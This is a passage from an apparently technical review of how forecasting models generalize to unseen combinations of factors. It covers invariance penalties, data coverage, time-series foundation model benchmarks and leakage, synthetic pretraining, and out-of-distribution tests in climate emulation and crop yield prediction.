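| **Real, settings chosen on training regimes** | 66.4 | 62.6 | 59.6 |
| **Real, settings chosen on the test regime** | 68.3 | 63.2 | 60.6 |

On the synthetic data, the search found much better models with the penalties than without them, but results on the training regimes gave no reason to choose those models. The broker example has the same problem, since every increase in β raised the average training error. On the real data, the penalties did worse than plain training even when the researchers could use the test regime to choose settings, so the choice of settings does not fully explain the poor results. These datasets may not contain a strong shortcut whose value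 differs between the training regimes. If so, the penalties had little to remove and only interfered with learning.

The forecasting task, Australian electricity demand, is a milder test because all of its regimes (months and holidays) occur in training, though holidays are rare. The root mean squared error was 397 for plain training and 415 for V-REx. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues did not run IRM because they could not adapt it to forecasting without major changes. The lowest error, 394, came from a penalty that limits how much information the network's internal representation carries and doesn't compare regimes. That error is only 3 below plain training's, which had a standard error of 9, so it is weak evidence of an improvement.

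### Regimes without labels

Most of these methods need a regime label for every training example, and a price history has none. FOIL, presented by Haoxin Liu and colleagues in 2024, infers the labels. It alternates between assigning stretches of history to regimes, keeping neighboring moments together, and training the forecaster to use features that work alike in all the inferred regimes. FOIL also modifies the training loss to account for outside influences missing from the inputs, which would otherwise look like differences between regimes. Liu and colleagues report that FOIL improved several existing forecasters.

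The inferred regimes must differ in the unstable relation while preserving the stable one. If someone shuffles the two years of broker data and splits them at random, the quote's error has an average variance of 2 in both halves, so the best weight on the quote is one third in each. The plain rule then has an IRM penalty of zero and wrongly appears invariant. Choosing the groups by outcome doesn't solve this, because it can break a stable relation. A group containing only hours with unusually high prices will include many hours with surprise outages, and even the correct rule will predict too low on average there.

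### Penalties designed for forecasting

Deng, Sprangers and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalization in Time Series Forecasting*, developed a penalty called Cedar for groups of related series, such as sales in different stores. It treats each series as a regime and adds up, over all pairs of regimes i and j,

d(i, j) × |L_i − L_j|^p

L_i is the average forecasting loss in regime i, d(i, j) measures how differently the network represents the two regimes, and p is 1 or 2. If p is 2 and all the distances are equal, the penalty is a rescaled V-REx penalty. A second version reduces the penalty for regimes whose losses vary a lot from one example to the next. This should help when some regimes are noisier than others, although a regime can be consistently hard to predict without having variable losses.

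The researchers trained on 80 percent of the series in each dataset and tested on the rest. For traffic at new measuring stations in California, DeepAR, a recurrent forecaster, had a total absolute error equal to 8.9 percent of the total traffic. Cedar reduced this to 7.6 percent, but a forecast that repeated the previous week's values had an error of 5.9 percent. A simpler penalty that only made the network's representations of different series more alike did about as well as Cedar, or better, on three of the four real datasets, so equalizing the losses seems to have contributed little on those three. When the researchers trained on only 20 or 40 percent of the series, plain training was more dependable.

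Two years later, Deng, Xiao and de Rijke tested Cedar again. For sales in new product categories, Cedar had cut DeepAR's error from 14.6 to 9.1 percent in the first study, but cut it only from 9.3 to 9.2 percent in the second. DeepAR without the penalty had improved so much that the penalty added almost nothing, much as in DomainBed. With another network, WaveNet, Cedar raised the error on web traffic from 14 to 33 percent.

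The paper's own method combines the independence penalty with an update at forecast time. The update treats the last part of the input window as the future and puts a noisy copy of the window's beginning in front of the rest to restore its length. It then takes one training step before the real forecast. The table shows errors as a percentage of the total actual values.

| | Repeat last season | DeepAR | DeepAR with Cedar | DeepAR with update only | DeepAR with full method |
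|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Web traffic** | 14.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| **Stock trading volume** | 25.7 | 22.5 | 20.9 | 24.4 | 23.5 |
| **Sales by store** | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| **Sales by category** | 11.1 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| **Power consumption** | 48.2 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| **Exchange rates** | 1.9 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

The update alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement on web traffic and power consumption. On sales and exchange rates, the hidden trend and seasonal parts clearly help too. It is unclear how much of that help comes from the penalty, because the researchers tested these parts by removing the trend-season split or the regime labels while keeping the penalty.

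Both studies test on new stores, stations or currencies with patterns similar to those in training. Neither separately tests new combinations of familiar factors, so the gains may not carry over to a case like the windy winter evening.

### What a penalty cannot supply

An invariance penalty can help with unseen combinations only if the wrong rule performs differently across training regimes. The earlier forecaster, with one weight 0.5 too high and the other 0.5 too low, has an excess error of 0.5 − 0.5ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two factors. If ρ is 0.95 in one training regime and 0.5 in another, the excess errors are 0.025 and 0.25, and V-REx penalizes the difference. If ρ is 0.95 in both, the excess errors are equal and the penalty is zero, although the weights are just as wrong.

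Even with suitable regimes, someone has to set the penalty's strength. One option is to leave out a whole training regime and choose the strength that works best on it. In the broker example, leaving out a year with s = 9 would favor β = 10,000 over 0 or 100, but leaving out a year with an unusually careful broker would favor β = 0. Deng and colleagues decided against this approach because good results on one set of held-out regimes don't guarantee good results on another. The approach also assumes that the held-out regime differs from the rest in a similar way to the future one.

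No penalty strength helps when the training data contain no information about the answer. In the market with the 30-euro surcharge for overloaded power lines, the six-term rule at the start of this section is right about the windy winter evening, and 2D − 2R is wrong. If each seen cell counts as a regime, both rules have zero error in every regime, so the IRM and V-REx penalties are zero for both. A penalty on the number of terms still selects 2D − 2R, which underprices the evening by 30 euros. The data and the penalty are the same as in the market without the surcharge, where this choice was correct. A single price from a windy winter evening would show which market the data came from.

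## More varied data, pretraining and larger models

Another way to handle unseen combinations is to collect data so varied that few combinations remain unseen. Large pretraining collections might achieve this without anyone having to list the factors.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Covering every combination quickly becomes impossible as the number of factors grows. Ten factors with five levels each form 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. An hourly price history would need more than 1,100 years to include them all, even if no combination ever repeated. In practice, most hours repeat common combinations. A combination that occurs once in 100,000 hours has only about an 8 percent chance of appearing in a year of data, even if the hours are independent.

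Very large datasets have gaps too. Uselis and colleagues checked which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. Most possible pairs were missing, and even plausible ones such as "tiny seat" appeared rarely or never.

But a forecaster needs far fewer combinations if the rule has a simple structure. An additive rule for ten factors has 41 unknowns: one base level, plus four differences for each factor. Each pair of factors that can interact adds another 4 × 4 = 16. Without noise, the number of well-chosen combinations needed equals the number of unknowns:

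| What the rule allows | 10 factors | 20 factors |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate effects that add up** | 41 | 81 |
| **Any interaction between two factors** | 761 | 3,121 |
| **Any interaction among up to three factors** | 8,441 | 76,081 |
| **Any interaction at all** | 9,765,625 | About 95 trillion |

Coverage is therefore realistic only if most interactions involve few factors and the model learns a rule with that structure. A flexible network that treats every combination as a separate case still needs the coverage given in the bottom row.

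### More images or more combinations

Uselis and colleagues tested the effect of the number of training images separately from the number of combinations they show. Their networks had to recognize two factors in each image, such as color and shape. When each factor had three values and each value appeared with only one value of the other factor, quadrupling the number of images barely helped. Accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80 percent lower than on seen ones.

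If every red object is a square and every blue one a circle, a network can name the shape by looking only at the color, however many such images it is trained on. The training set is like the diagonal of the price table, where any split of the effect between demand and renewables fits the prices.

The networks also generalized poorly when training paired each value with two others, covering six of the nine combinations. They were nearly perfect on those six, but on the other three their accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits fell by about 78 percent. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one factor fell much less, by 3 to 17 percent.

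More varied combinations did help, even when the total number of images stayed the same. The researchers describe three phases:

| Share of combinations in training | Can a simple classifier read the factors from the network's features? | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| **Up to 10%** | Poorly | About chance |
| **25 to 75%** | Yes | 60 to 80% |
| **Above 75%** | Yes | Above 90% on most datasets |

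These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the test combinations to choose when to stop training. The networks developed the internal representation assumed by the two-combinations theorem only in the last phase.

The share of combinations a forecaster must see may fall as the number of combinations grows. If it stayed at three quarters, a forecaster with ten five-level factors would have to see 7.3 million combinations. Redhardt and colleagues found such a fall when they trained standard feedforward networks on artificial tasks that each mix a few modules from a larger set. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 on new mixtures grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

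A possible reason is that memorizing the tasks becomes more complicated than learning the rule they share. A network that stores every task separately needs room for all of them. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. They do not prove that training will find this solution.

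The choice of training tasks still mattered. The networks failed when training left out a module or split the modules into groups that never mixed. Accuracy also dropped noticeably when a few modules were rare in training, but not when a few were very common.

### What larger models add

Redhardt and colleagues also found that larger networks generalized better to new mixtures if they had enough data. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that compositional reasoning improved consistently with model size. But on *COGITAO* (2025), a benchmark of visual puzzles, increasing model size from 1 million to 25 million parameters brought no noticeable improvement. All of the models were trained on 100,000 examples, so a lack of varied data may have limited them.

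*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) tests language models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on two-step tasks, with 64 attempts per task. After training that included genuine two-step combinations, the models solved 17.0, 20.4 and 25.4 percent of new combinations, so the larger models learned more from the same examples. After training on single steps alone, all three stayed at or near the noise floor. Even the largest model trained on two-step combinations solved only 1.2 percent of three-step tasks and 2.4 percent of four-step tasks.

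In Potosnak and colleagues' tests, larger T5 forecasters predicted sums of waves better than smaller ones only when they had trained on sums. A larger size seems to help a model use the combinations in its training data more than it makes up for missing ones.

### What carries over to forecasting

These results suggest that the number of rows in a dataset is a poor measure of its value. Adding a year with unusual weather could be far more useful than recording electricity prices every 15 minutes instead of every hour, which would quadruple the number of rows without adding a new kind of day.

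Prices from other countries could fill some gaps, but the rule may differ there. Suppose a neighboring country has had windy winter evenings with a net load of 35 GW, but its fuel-burning stations cost 3 euros per gigawatt instead of 2. The price there was 105 euros, so a forecaster that copied it would predict a price 35 euros too high at home. To use the foreign data correctly, the forecaster has to infer the difference in fuel cost from its inputs.

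Redhardt and colleagues tested a version of this inference by giving their networks a few examples of each task instead of a direct description. R² on new mixtures was still 0.97. This is encouraging for forecasters, which also have to infer the current regime from a window of data. However, the researchers focused on tasks that the input fully specifies, whereas past prices often leave the regime ambiguous.

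Researchers also rarely know which combinations a real dataset contains. Redhardt and colleagues therefore used artificial data, and they consider it an open question how to choose suitable training data for real problems.

### Foundation models and GIFT-Eval

Time-series foundation models are the largest practical test of varied pretraining. GIFT-Eval, one of their main public benchmarks, compares them across 97 configurations of datasets and forecasting tasks. It reports MASE, which measures absolute error, and CRPS, which scores the whole predicted range of outcomes. Both are relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the values from one season earlier, so a score of 0.66 means an error about a third lower than the naive forecast's.

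In September, The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) ranked Google's TimesFM-3 first among the models it compared. Mistral's Timestral passed TimesFM-3 in October. The Timestral scores below are Mistral's, as reported in Le Fil IA's *Mistral AI lance Timestral, une famille de modèles de prévision* (2026), and the other scores are from The Forecasting Company.

| | Parameters | MASE | CRPS |
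|---|---|---|---|
| **Timestral** | 209 million | 0.658 | 0.446 |
| **TimesFM-3** | 331 million | 0.667 | 0.456 |
| **Granite-PatchTST-FM** | 385 million | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| **t0-beta** | 256 million | 0.687 | 0.474 |
| **Toto-2.0** | 2.45 billion | 0.696 | 0.476 |
| **TiRex-2** | 82.5 million | 0.697 | 0.478 |

A newer model from The Forecasting Company, t0-gamma, was close behind Timestral with a MASE of 0.661. Size explains little of the ranking, since the largest model in the table is fifth. Mistral reports that larger Timestral models forecast better, but the version with 123 million parameters scores within 0.2 percent of the largest. Pretraining and size also had mixed effects in *PhysBiasBench*.

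These scores are good evidence that one model can forecast many new series without retraining, but a new series need not contain a new combination of underlying factors. Hourly electricity use in a city absent from training may have the same daily and weekly cycles as thousands of training series. *TS-Arena* (2025) lists the properties that GIFT-Eval varies, including how often the data are recorded and how far ahead the model must forecast. The list does not include whether the underlying factors appeared together in training.

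An average can also hide failures on unseen combinations. If these combinations make up 2 percent of the test hours and a model's error triples on them, its average error rises by only 4 percent, slightly less than the gap between TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2. A model with this weakness could still rank near the top. Similarly, Ghoroghchian and colleagues found that Chronos-2, a leading model, fails on some very simple patterns.

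Test data can also leak into pretraining, in which case a combination in the test may no longer be unseen. According to Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, the training data for TimesFM-3 include GiftEvalPretrain, a collection meant for pretraining models that will be evaluated on GIFT-Eval. GIFT-Eval also flags possible leaks, but *fev-bench* notes that this relies on developers to disclose their training data. In *TS-Arena*, developers register live forecasts before the outcomes are known. This prevents leaks, but the test still includes only the combinations that happen to occur.

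The effect of leaks on scores seems to vary widely. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark's three leaked datasets, the affected models had errors "47% - 184% lower" than the best unaffected ones. An error can't be more than 100 percent lower than another, so the figures probably mean that the unaffected models' errors were 47 to 184 percent higher.

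In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) found a much smaller effect for Chronos. They compared its forecasts for rain gauges in its training data with its forecasts for nearby gauges outside that data, over the same years. Chronos did no better on the gauges it was trained on. After adjusting for how hard each record was to forecast, the researchers estimated that any advantage was below about 5 percent of the model's loss, or 6 percent if they allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms. The result covers only daily rainfall and one family of models.

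A second experiment added copies of chosen records to the training data. Most models forecast a copied record detectably better only after 8 to 80 exposures, and Moirai showed no effect after 320. Chronos's original training data probably included each day of the rain records only about once. The result suggests that a rare combination could be in a huge training set and still have little effect on the model, although learning a rule is different from memorizing a record.

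### Pretraining on artificial series

Developers can also generate the variety they need. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) present a library of 32 generators for artificial series and test when such data help. They pretrained two small models, the neural network N-HiTS and the tree-based LightGBM, on artificial series alone. They then compared each with the same kind of model trained from scratch on real series from M4, a standard forecasting collection.

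With only a few dozen observations per series, the pretrained N-HiTS had an error 26 to 34 percent lower on daily, monthly and quarterly data. With the full history, its error was 7 to 17 percent higher at every frequency except hourly, where it did much worse. The point at which training from scratch became better varied:

| | Observations per series | Length of history |
|---|---|---|
| **Quarterly** | 84 | 21 years |
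| **Monthly** | 172 | 14 years |
| **Weekly** | 220 | 4 years |
| **Daily** | 317 | 10 months |

The pretrained model gained little from a longer history because its weights stayed fixed and its input covered only a short recent window, while the model trained from scratch kept learning from the additional data. Training the latter for 1,000 steps instead of 300 moved the crossover points only slightly.

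On hourly data, the pretrained N-HiTS was less accurate than the model trained from scratch at every history length. Its error was 51 percent higher with 96 observations and 4.6 times as high with the full history. Real hourly series usually have a strong daily cycle, but few of the artificial ones had any. On a scale where 1 is a perfect daily cycle, the median strength was 0.92 in the M4 series and 0.03 in the artificial ones.

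Sprangers and colleagues added daily and weekly cycles to the same artificial series and trained the models again. The table shows errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast:

| Observations per series | 96 | 240 | 672 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **N-HiTS** | 2.34 | 2.72 | 4.52 | 5.38 |
| **N-HiTS with added cycles** | 1.34 | 1.44 | 1.80 | 2.01 |
| **LightGBM** | 3.17 | 3.46 | 5.83 | 6.37 |
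| **LightGBM with added cycles** | 1.49 | 1.61 | 2.15 | 2.49 |

The added cycles reduced the error by 43 to 63 percent across all history lengths. N-HiTS now beat training from scratch by 16 percent with 96 observations, but still lost by 70 percent with the full history. Much of the remaining increase in error with longer histories came from how the model rescaled its inputs. Rescaling each input window separately stopped the relative error from growing.

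The models failed on a factor missing from the original hourly data, daily cycles, rather than on a new combination of familiar factors. The researchers added daily cycles at random to many kinds of series, which also created many new combinations. A comparison with cycles added to only one kind of series would show whether those combinations mattered or the models only needed to see daily cycles somewhere.

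More variety did not always help. Removing the classical generators, such as those based on exponential smoothing, raised the error by about 2 percent, but removing a group that included chaotic systems and long-memory noise lowered it by about 1 percent. Both effects are small, and the figures exclude hourly data.

The small pretrained models are still not a good choice in practice. A simple statistical method had the lowest error in nine of ten comparisons, and even with daily cycles the pretrained models did worse than the seasonal naive forecast on hourly data. Sprangers and colleagues, who work for the company that develops the library, note that their N-HiTS is about 700 times smaller than Chronos-2. Larger models may benefit more from artificial data. Chronos-2 learned how related series affect each other from artificial data alone, so the combinations it was trained on depended on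 the generators its developers chose.

### Recombining real series

Another way to add variety is to cut up real series and recombine the pieces. *Compositionality in Time Series* does this with intensive-care patients' records, using a method from language processing. In text, the method looks for phrases that occur in the same surroundings, such as "picks … up" and "puts … down" in "She picks the suitcase up" and "She puts the suitcase down". It can then swap one for the other, turning "He picks the box up" into "He puts the box down".

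For patient records, the researchers divided each series into three-hour blocks and gave similar blocks the same symbol. They then swapped fragments that occurred in the same surroundings to create new 48-hour records. A forecaster trained only on the recombined records had an error about 1 percent higher than one trained on the originals. With random cutting and pasting, the error was about 10 percent higher on one dataset and 17 percent higher on the other.

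Models trained on the recombined records also did better than models trained on the original data at a related task, predicting organ failure scores. The advantage grew as the researchers generated more records.

The method produces realistic new sequences, but the evaluation tested the forecasters on ordinary patient records and didn't withhold any combinations. The method also uses only fragments with matching surroundings, so the new records stay close to the old ones. This makes them more plausible but limits how far they can extend coverage.

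Chronos used a simpler method during training, taking weighted averages of real series. This can create new combinations of patterns. For example, averaging a series that has a daily cycle with one that has a weekly cycle gives a series with both. Sprangers and colleagues cite a test in which this method improved forecasts of new datasets. However, they also cite a 2026 study by Cazaux and colleagues in which adding artificial data to a full set of real training data increased the error in 67 percent of trials.

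No weighted average of the five seen cells can produce the windy winter evening, with 70 GW of demand and 35 GW of renewables, because the only seen cell with 70 GW of demand has little wind. For example, averaging a calm winter evening (70 GW of demand and 5 GW of renewables) with a mild, windy day (40 GW and 35 GW) gives 55 GW of demand and 20 GW of renewables, which the price history already contains.

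A designer could instead take demand from the winter evening and renewables from the windy day. This gives the right inputs but no price to train on. The two original prices were 130 and 10 euros, and finding the correct price of 70 requires a rule for how demand and renewables together determine the price.

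## Whether synthetic results carry over to real data

The designer of a synthetic benchmark knows the rule that generates its data, but nobody has written down the full rule behind a real electricity price. A forecaster that passes or fails a synthetic test may therefore behave differently when a power company uses it. This is a question of external validity, or whether a result holds outside the setting that produced it.

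### What real data leave open

Real data have no labels for their factors or regimes. *FinRegimeBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that identify regimes in financial markets, uses stand-ins for the true regimes of real markets and adds a synthetic study in which the regimes are known. In one group of synthetic series, daily volatility is 0.8 percent in calm periods and 2 percent in periods of stress. In the other group, volatility and correlation are the same in every regime, and the regimes differ only in how one day's movement carries over to the next, so someone who labeled these series by volatility would see a single regime.

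Real regimes also blend into each other, whereas a synthetic series can switch regimes at a single step. For example, German wind and solar output grew over several years, so no particular hour separates the old market from the new one.

Several things can also change at once. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) describes the February 2021 winter storm in Texas, when heating demand reached a record, power plants froze and sensors failed in one chain of events. Forecasters with low errors on held-out data had to predict demand under these conditions. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, demand forecasters had errors several times their usual size.

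Zhao and colleagues want benchmarks to imitate disasters by applying a disruption of known type and strength to an existing series. They discuss the objection that an invented disaster is less real than a recorded one. They reply that a scenario is realistic if it has the structure of real failures, and that recorded disasters are too rare for thorough testing.

Simulating disruptions in real data works well for faulty sensors, because a broken sensor doesn't change the true future price, so the researcher still knows the right answer. It works less well for disruptions that would change the price, such as adding wind to a calm winter evening, because the researcher then has to calculate the new prices from an assumed rule.

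### Separating an unfamiliar season from a hard one

A new regime may also be harder to predict. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues address this problem in tests of climate emulators, learned models that replace slow parts of a climate simulation. Their regimes are the seasons, which are easy to label and return every year. The data come from a simulation, but nobody designed it to test recombination, so the tests fall between synthetic and real data.

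They use the same measure of robustness as in their radiation experiment, the relative error:

relative error = (error in season j after training on season i) / (error in season j after training on season j)

Suppose an emulator trained on winter has an error of 4 in winter and 6 in summer. If an emulator of the same kind trained on summer has an error of 5 in summer, the relative error is 6/5, or 1.2. Half of the increase from 4 to 6 then comes from summer being harder to predict.

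The researchers trained seven kinds of emulator, including the top five entries in a public competition. They used the first eight of ten years of simulated climate for training and validation and the last two for testing. They trained each kind separately on each season in each of four regions (the tropics and middle latitudes of each hemisphere), with three random seeds, for a total of 7 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 336 models. They then tested each model on the other three seasons, which gave 1,008 results.

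To measure how much two seasons differ, they used energy distance:

distance = 2 × average ‖x − y‖ − average ‖x − x′‖ − average ‖y − y′‖

Here x and x′ are random samples from one season, and y and y′ are random samples from the other. Suppose winter days are 0 or 10 degrees with equal probability, and summer days are 10 or 20. A random winter day and a random summer day differ by 10 degrees on average, while two random days from the same season differ by 5. The distance is therefore 2 × 10 − 5 − 5 = 10. It would be zero if the two seasons had the same temperature distribution.

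Relative error tended to rise with distance in every region and for every kind of emulator. Across the seven kinds, the correlation between distance and the logarithm of relative error ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, so distance accounts for about 12 to 29 percent of the variation. (Using logarithms, like using the geometric mean, avoids the distortion in ShiftDamage.) The correlations cover 906 of the expected 1,008 data points, and the missing 102 are all from the southern middle latitudes.

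The relation is loose partly because the distance counts every variable, including those that matter little for a given prediction. For example, emulators trained on winter data predicted surface radiation better in spring than in autumn, although spring is farther from winter overall. Spring air is still cold and dry, like winter air, and temperature and moisture largely determine how much heat radiation reaches the ground.

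The relative error was sometimes below 1. Emulators trained on autumn data predicted summer changes in the amount of cloud water and ice better than those trained on summer data. The autumn values covered most of the summer range and included more extremes, so summer was hardly out of distribution for this variable.

Relative error requires a reference model trained on the new regime. Researchers can train one for any season, but they can't train one for a future climate because no observations of it exist yet.

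### From seasons to decades

Seasonal tests help judge how models will handle climate change if the models that do well in a new season also do well in a new climate. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues checked this with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a weather model. They randomly drew 200 network designs, varying properties such as size and learning rate. Each network predicted monthly rainfall at a location from temperature, water vapor and the height of a pressure level in the middle of the atmosphere.

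In each region, the researchers trained every design twice, once on a single season and once on all months of 1979 to 1988. They tested the first version on the opposite season and the second on 2019 to 2025. In three of the four regions, designs with lower errors in the new season also had significantly lower errors in the later climate. The fourth region showed no clear relation, which the researchers attribute to a climate shift too weak to separate good designs from bad ones.

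This result is weaker support for seasonal tests than it may appear, because the researchers compared raw errors here instead of relative ones. A network that is better at predicting rainfall in general will do well on both tests, even if seasons and climate change pose quite different problems. The researchers removed the designs with the highest training errors, but this reduces the effect only partly. Correlating the two relative errors would be a stricter test. All 200 designs were also plain networks with the same three inputs, so the check doesn't show whether a ranking of different kinds of emulators would carry over.

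The researchers suggest that the ratio of test error to training error can predict where the seasonal test will work. For the climate shift, however, calculating that ratio requires data from the later climate.

### Emissions without precedent

Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, tested emulators under conditions beyond the historical record. The emulators predict monthly temperature and rainfall from carbon dioxide, methane, sulfur dioxide and soot. They include U-Net, a convolutional network; ConvLSTM, a convolutional network with memory; and ClimaX, a transformer pretrained on climate simulations.

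The researchers trained all three on simulated climate from 1850 to 2014 and held out a random tenth of the samples as a baseline test. They then ran tests on 2015 to 2023 and on two scenarios that run to 2100. The table shows how much the error changed from the baseline for data from the climate model EC-Earth3.

| Change in error (%) | 2015–2023 | Strong emission cuts | Very high emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
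| **Temperature:** U-Net | −2.9 | −3.6 | −3.9 |
| **Temperature:** ConvLSTM | −3.6 | −4.2 | −4.6 |
| **Temperature:** ClimaX | +4.8 | +4.6 | +8.2 |
| **Rainfall:** U-Net | +2.3 | +4.2 | +7.2 |
| **Rainfall:** ConvLSTM | +1.9 | +3.8 | +6.7 |
| **Rainfall:** ClimaX | +5.2 | +4.8 | +8.4 |

With a second climate model, every change went in the same direction but was smaller.

These emulators were already inaccurate in familiar conditions, with errors of about 0.8 to 1.1, while the best emulators reach 0.2 to 0.3. Their high starting error makes the increase under such an extreme scenario look small in percentage terms. ClimaX's rainfall error rose from 0.793 to 0.860, or 8 percent, but the same absolute increase would be 27 percent for an emulator that started at 0.25.

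The percentages also reflect both how unfamiliar the future scenarios are and how hard they are to predict. U-Net and ConvLSTM had lower temperature errors in the future scenarios than in the years they were trained on. The researchers think a steady warming trend is easier to predict than the fluctuations in the historical record. Future rainfall, on the other hand, may be harder to predict even for an emulator trained on it. Training reference emulators on the scenarios would have shown how much of each change in error comes from difficulty.

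ClimaX's errors increased the most but were still the lowest. Its pretraining included historical runs from the same collection of climate models, which may have made its results look better than they would on truly new data.

### Crops in an unfamiliar region

*A Systematic Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Crop Yield Prediction* (Chakravarty, 2026) uses recorded harvests from more than 1,200 US counties. The forecasters trained on data from 2017 to 2021 and predicted soybean and corn yields for 2022. The counties belong to seven farm regions, and one test left the whole region being predicted out of the training data.

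The table shows the soybean results of GNN-RNN, a network that combines several years of weather with information from neighboring counties. Errors are root mean squared errors in bushels per acre. The constant forecast is the region's average yield in 2022, and its error can be calculated from the other figures.

| Withheld region | GNN-RNN error | Error of constant forecast | R² | Correlation |
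|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eastern Uplands** | 6.4 | 11.8 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| **Northern Great Plains** | 6.3 | 7.3 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| **Heartland** | 8.1 | 8.5 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| **Northern Crescent** | 9.8 | 8.6 | −0.29 | −0.03 |
| **Mississippi Portal** | 10.5 | 7.9 | −0.76 | −0.10 |
| **Prairie Gateway** | 25.0 | 16.2 | −1.38 | 0.31 |
| **Southern Seaboard** | 12.1 | 7.4 | −1.66 | −0.41 |

In four of the seven regions, the network had a negative R², meaning it did worse than a constant forecast of the 2022 average. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody knew that average in advance. A forecaster can also rank all counties correctly and still have a negative R². If the yields are 40, 50 and 60 and the forecasts are 60, 70 and 80, the correlation is 1 but R² is −5. But in three of those four regions, the correlation was near zero or negative, so the network also failed to tell high-yield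 counties from low-yield ones.

The Prairie Gateway, a hot and dry region, had by far the largest error, but even a network trained there had an error of 11.7, compared with 5.5 to 8.0 for networks trained and tested in any one of the other regions. The relative error for the Prairie Gateway is therefore about 2.1. A network trained only on the Southern Seaboard had an error of 11.2 in the Prairie Gateway, slightly lower than that of the network trained there.

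Chakravarty also calculated relative errors for three cases in which the forecaster trained on three regions and predicted a fourth. For soybeans, they were 1.27 to 1.59 for GNN-RNN and 1.01 to 1.14 for MMST-ViT, a transformer that also uses satellite images. GNN-RNN still had the lower actual error in all three cases, for both soybeans and corn. These figures may understate the effect of the new region, because the forecasters trained on three regions and the reference models on only one.

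### Which shifts these tests contain

None of these studies measured how much of its shift consists of unseen combinations. The table gives a rough judgment based on their designs:

| | Likely unseen combinations | Extrapolation and other changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Winter to summer** | Mild air with strong sunlight | Heat and moisture above the winter range |
| **1979–1988 to 2019–2025** | Few | Some record heat, but mostly familiar values in new proportions |
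| **Historical emissions to future scenarios** | High carbon dioxide with little sulfur pollution | More carbon dioxide in the air than in any training year |
| **Other farm regions to the Prairie Gateway** | Familiar soils and crops in a drier climate | More extreme heat and dryness, and irrigation that the inputs don't show |

The world warmed by only about a degree between the two periods in the second row, while many places in the middle latitudes vary by 20 degrees or more between winter and summer. This helps explain the row's result, which may look surprising for a test of climate change.

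Irrigation can make the same rule look like a new one, as wind did for the forecaster that received only past prices. A forecaster trained on rain-fed farms learns that dry weather lowers yields, so it will underestimate the yield of an irrigated field in dry weather.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues treat climate change as a change in the inputs alone, while Agana Navarro and colleagues hold that it also changes how outcomes depend on the inputs. Both can be right because their climate emulators receive different inputs. The physics linking sunlight, clouds and heat at one location stays the same, but the same level of carbon dioxide can occur with different temperatures, depending on how long the oceans have had to warm.

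*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones* (2025) separates extrapolation from recombination more clearly. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of the weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. One training set included all storms, another excluded the strongest ones (Categories 3 to 5), and others excluded those only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

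The version trained without any strong storms could not forecast them accurately, which is a failure to extrapolate. The versions trained on strong storms in other oceans showed some skill in the ocean where their training data had none. For them, a strong storm in that ocean combined a strength and a location that had each appeared in training, but never together. All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so an average score would not have revealed the difference.

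### What a synthetic test can refute

A synthetic test can refute a general claim with a single counterexample. For example, a forecaster that fits single waves well but fails on sums of two of them cannot recombine all the patterns it has learned separately, provided a reference forecast shows that the task is solvable. Similarly, Xue's synthetic series refute the claim that the model with the best backtest will always do best after a shift.

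A forecaster's failure after a synthetic shift does not show that it will fail in a particular market. The rule that Xue selected by backtest had the highest error of four methods after the synthetic shift, but the second lowest after the real German shift. Real data may contain clues that the synthetic data lack, or the real shift may be milder.

Success on a synthetic test shows that a design can work when its assumptions hold, and it may suggest which designs to try on real data. But it doesn't show that the assumptions hold for the real data. For example, an additive forecaster that passes every test on additive data will still underpredict the electricity price on a windy winter evening if power lines overload.

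### Pairing a synthetic test with a real one

Xue tested the same four methods on synthetic and real data, which allows a limited paired comparison. The same method was best on both datasets. Four of the six pairwise rankings matched, and the other two reversed. Four methods are too few to estimate how well rankings carry over in general. The two shifts also differed, because the synthetic cycles changed only in timing, while German renewable output rose by nearly three standard deviations.

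A closer pairing would use the same missing combination in both tests. For electricity prices, it could work like this:

1. Choose a combination that does occur in the real history, such as high demand with strong wind. Remove those hours from the training data, along with every training window that overlaps them.
2. Make a synthetic twin of the dataset. Keep the real demand and wind, but replace the prices with ones from a known rule plus noise, and remove the same hours.
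3. Train the same forecasters on both datasets. For the relative error, also train reference versions that keep the chosen hours and lose an equal number of ordinary ones.
4. Use the results on the twin to predict which forecasters will fail on the real prices, and record the predictions before scoring them.

If a forecaster has a high relative error on both datasets, the missing combination is the likely cause. If it does well on the twin but badly on the real prices, the known rule probably lacks something important, such as a surcharge for overloaded lines. The researcher can add a surcharge to the twin and see whether the same failure appears. If the forecaster fails only on the twin, that suggests the real prices contain clues that the rule left out.

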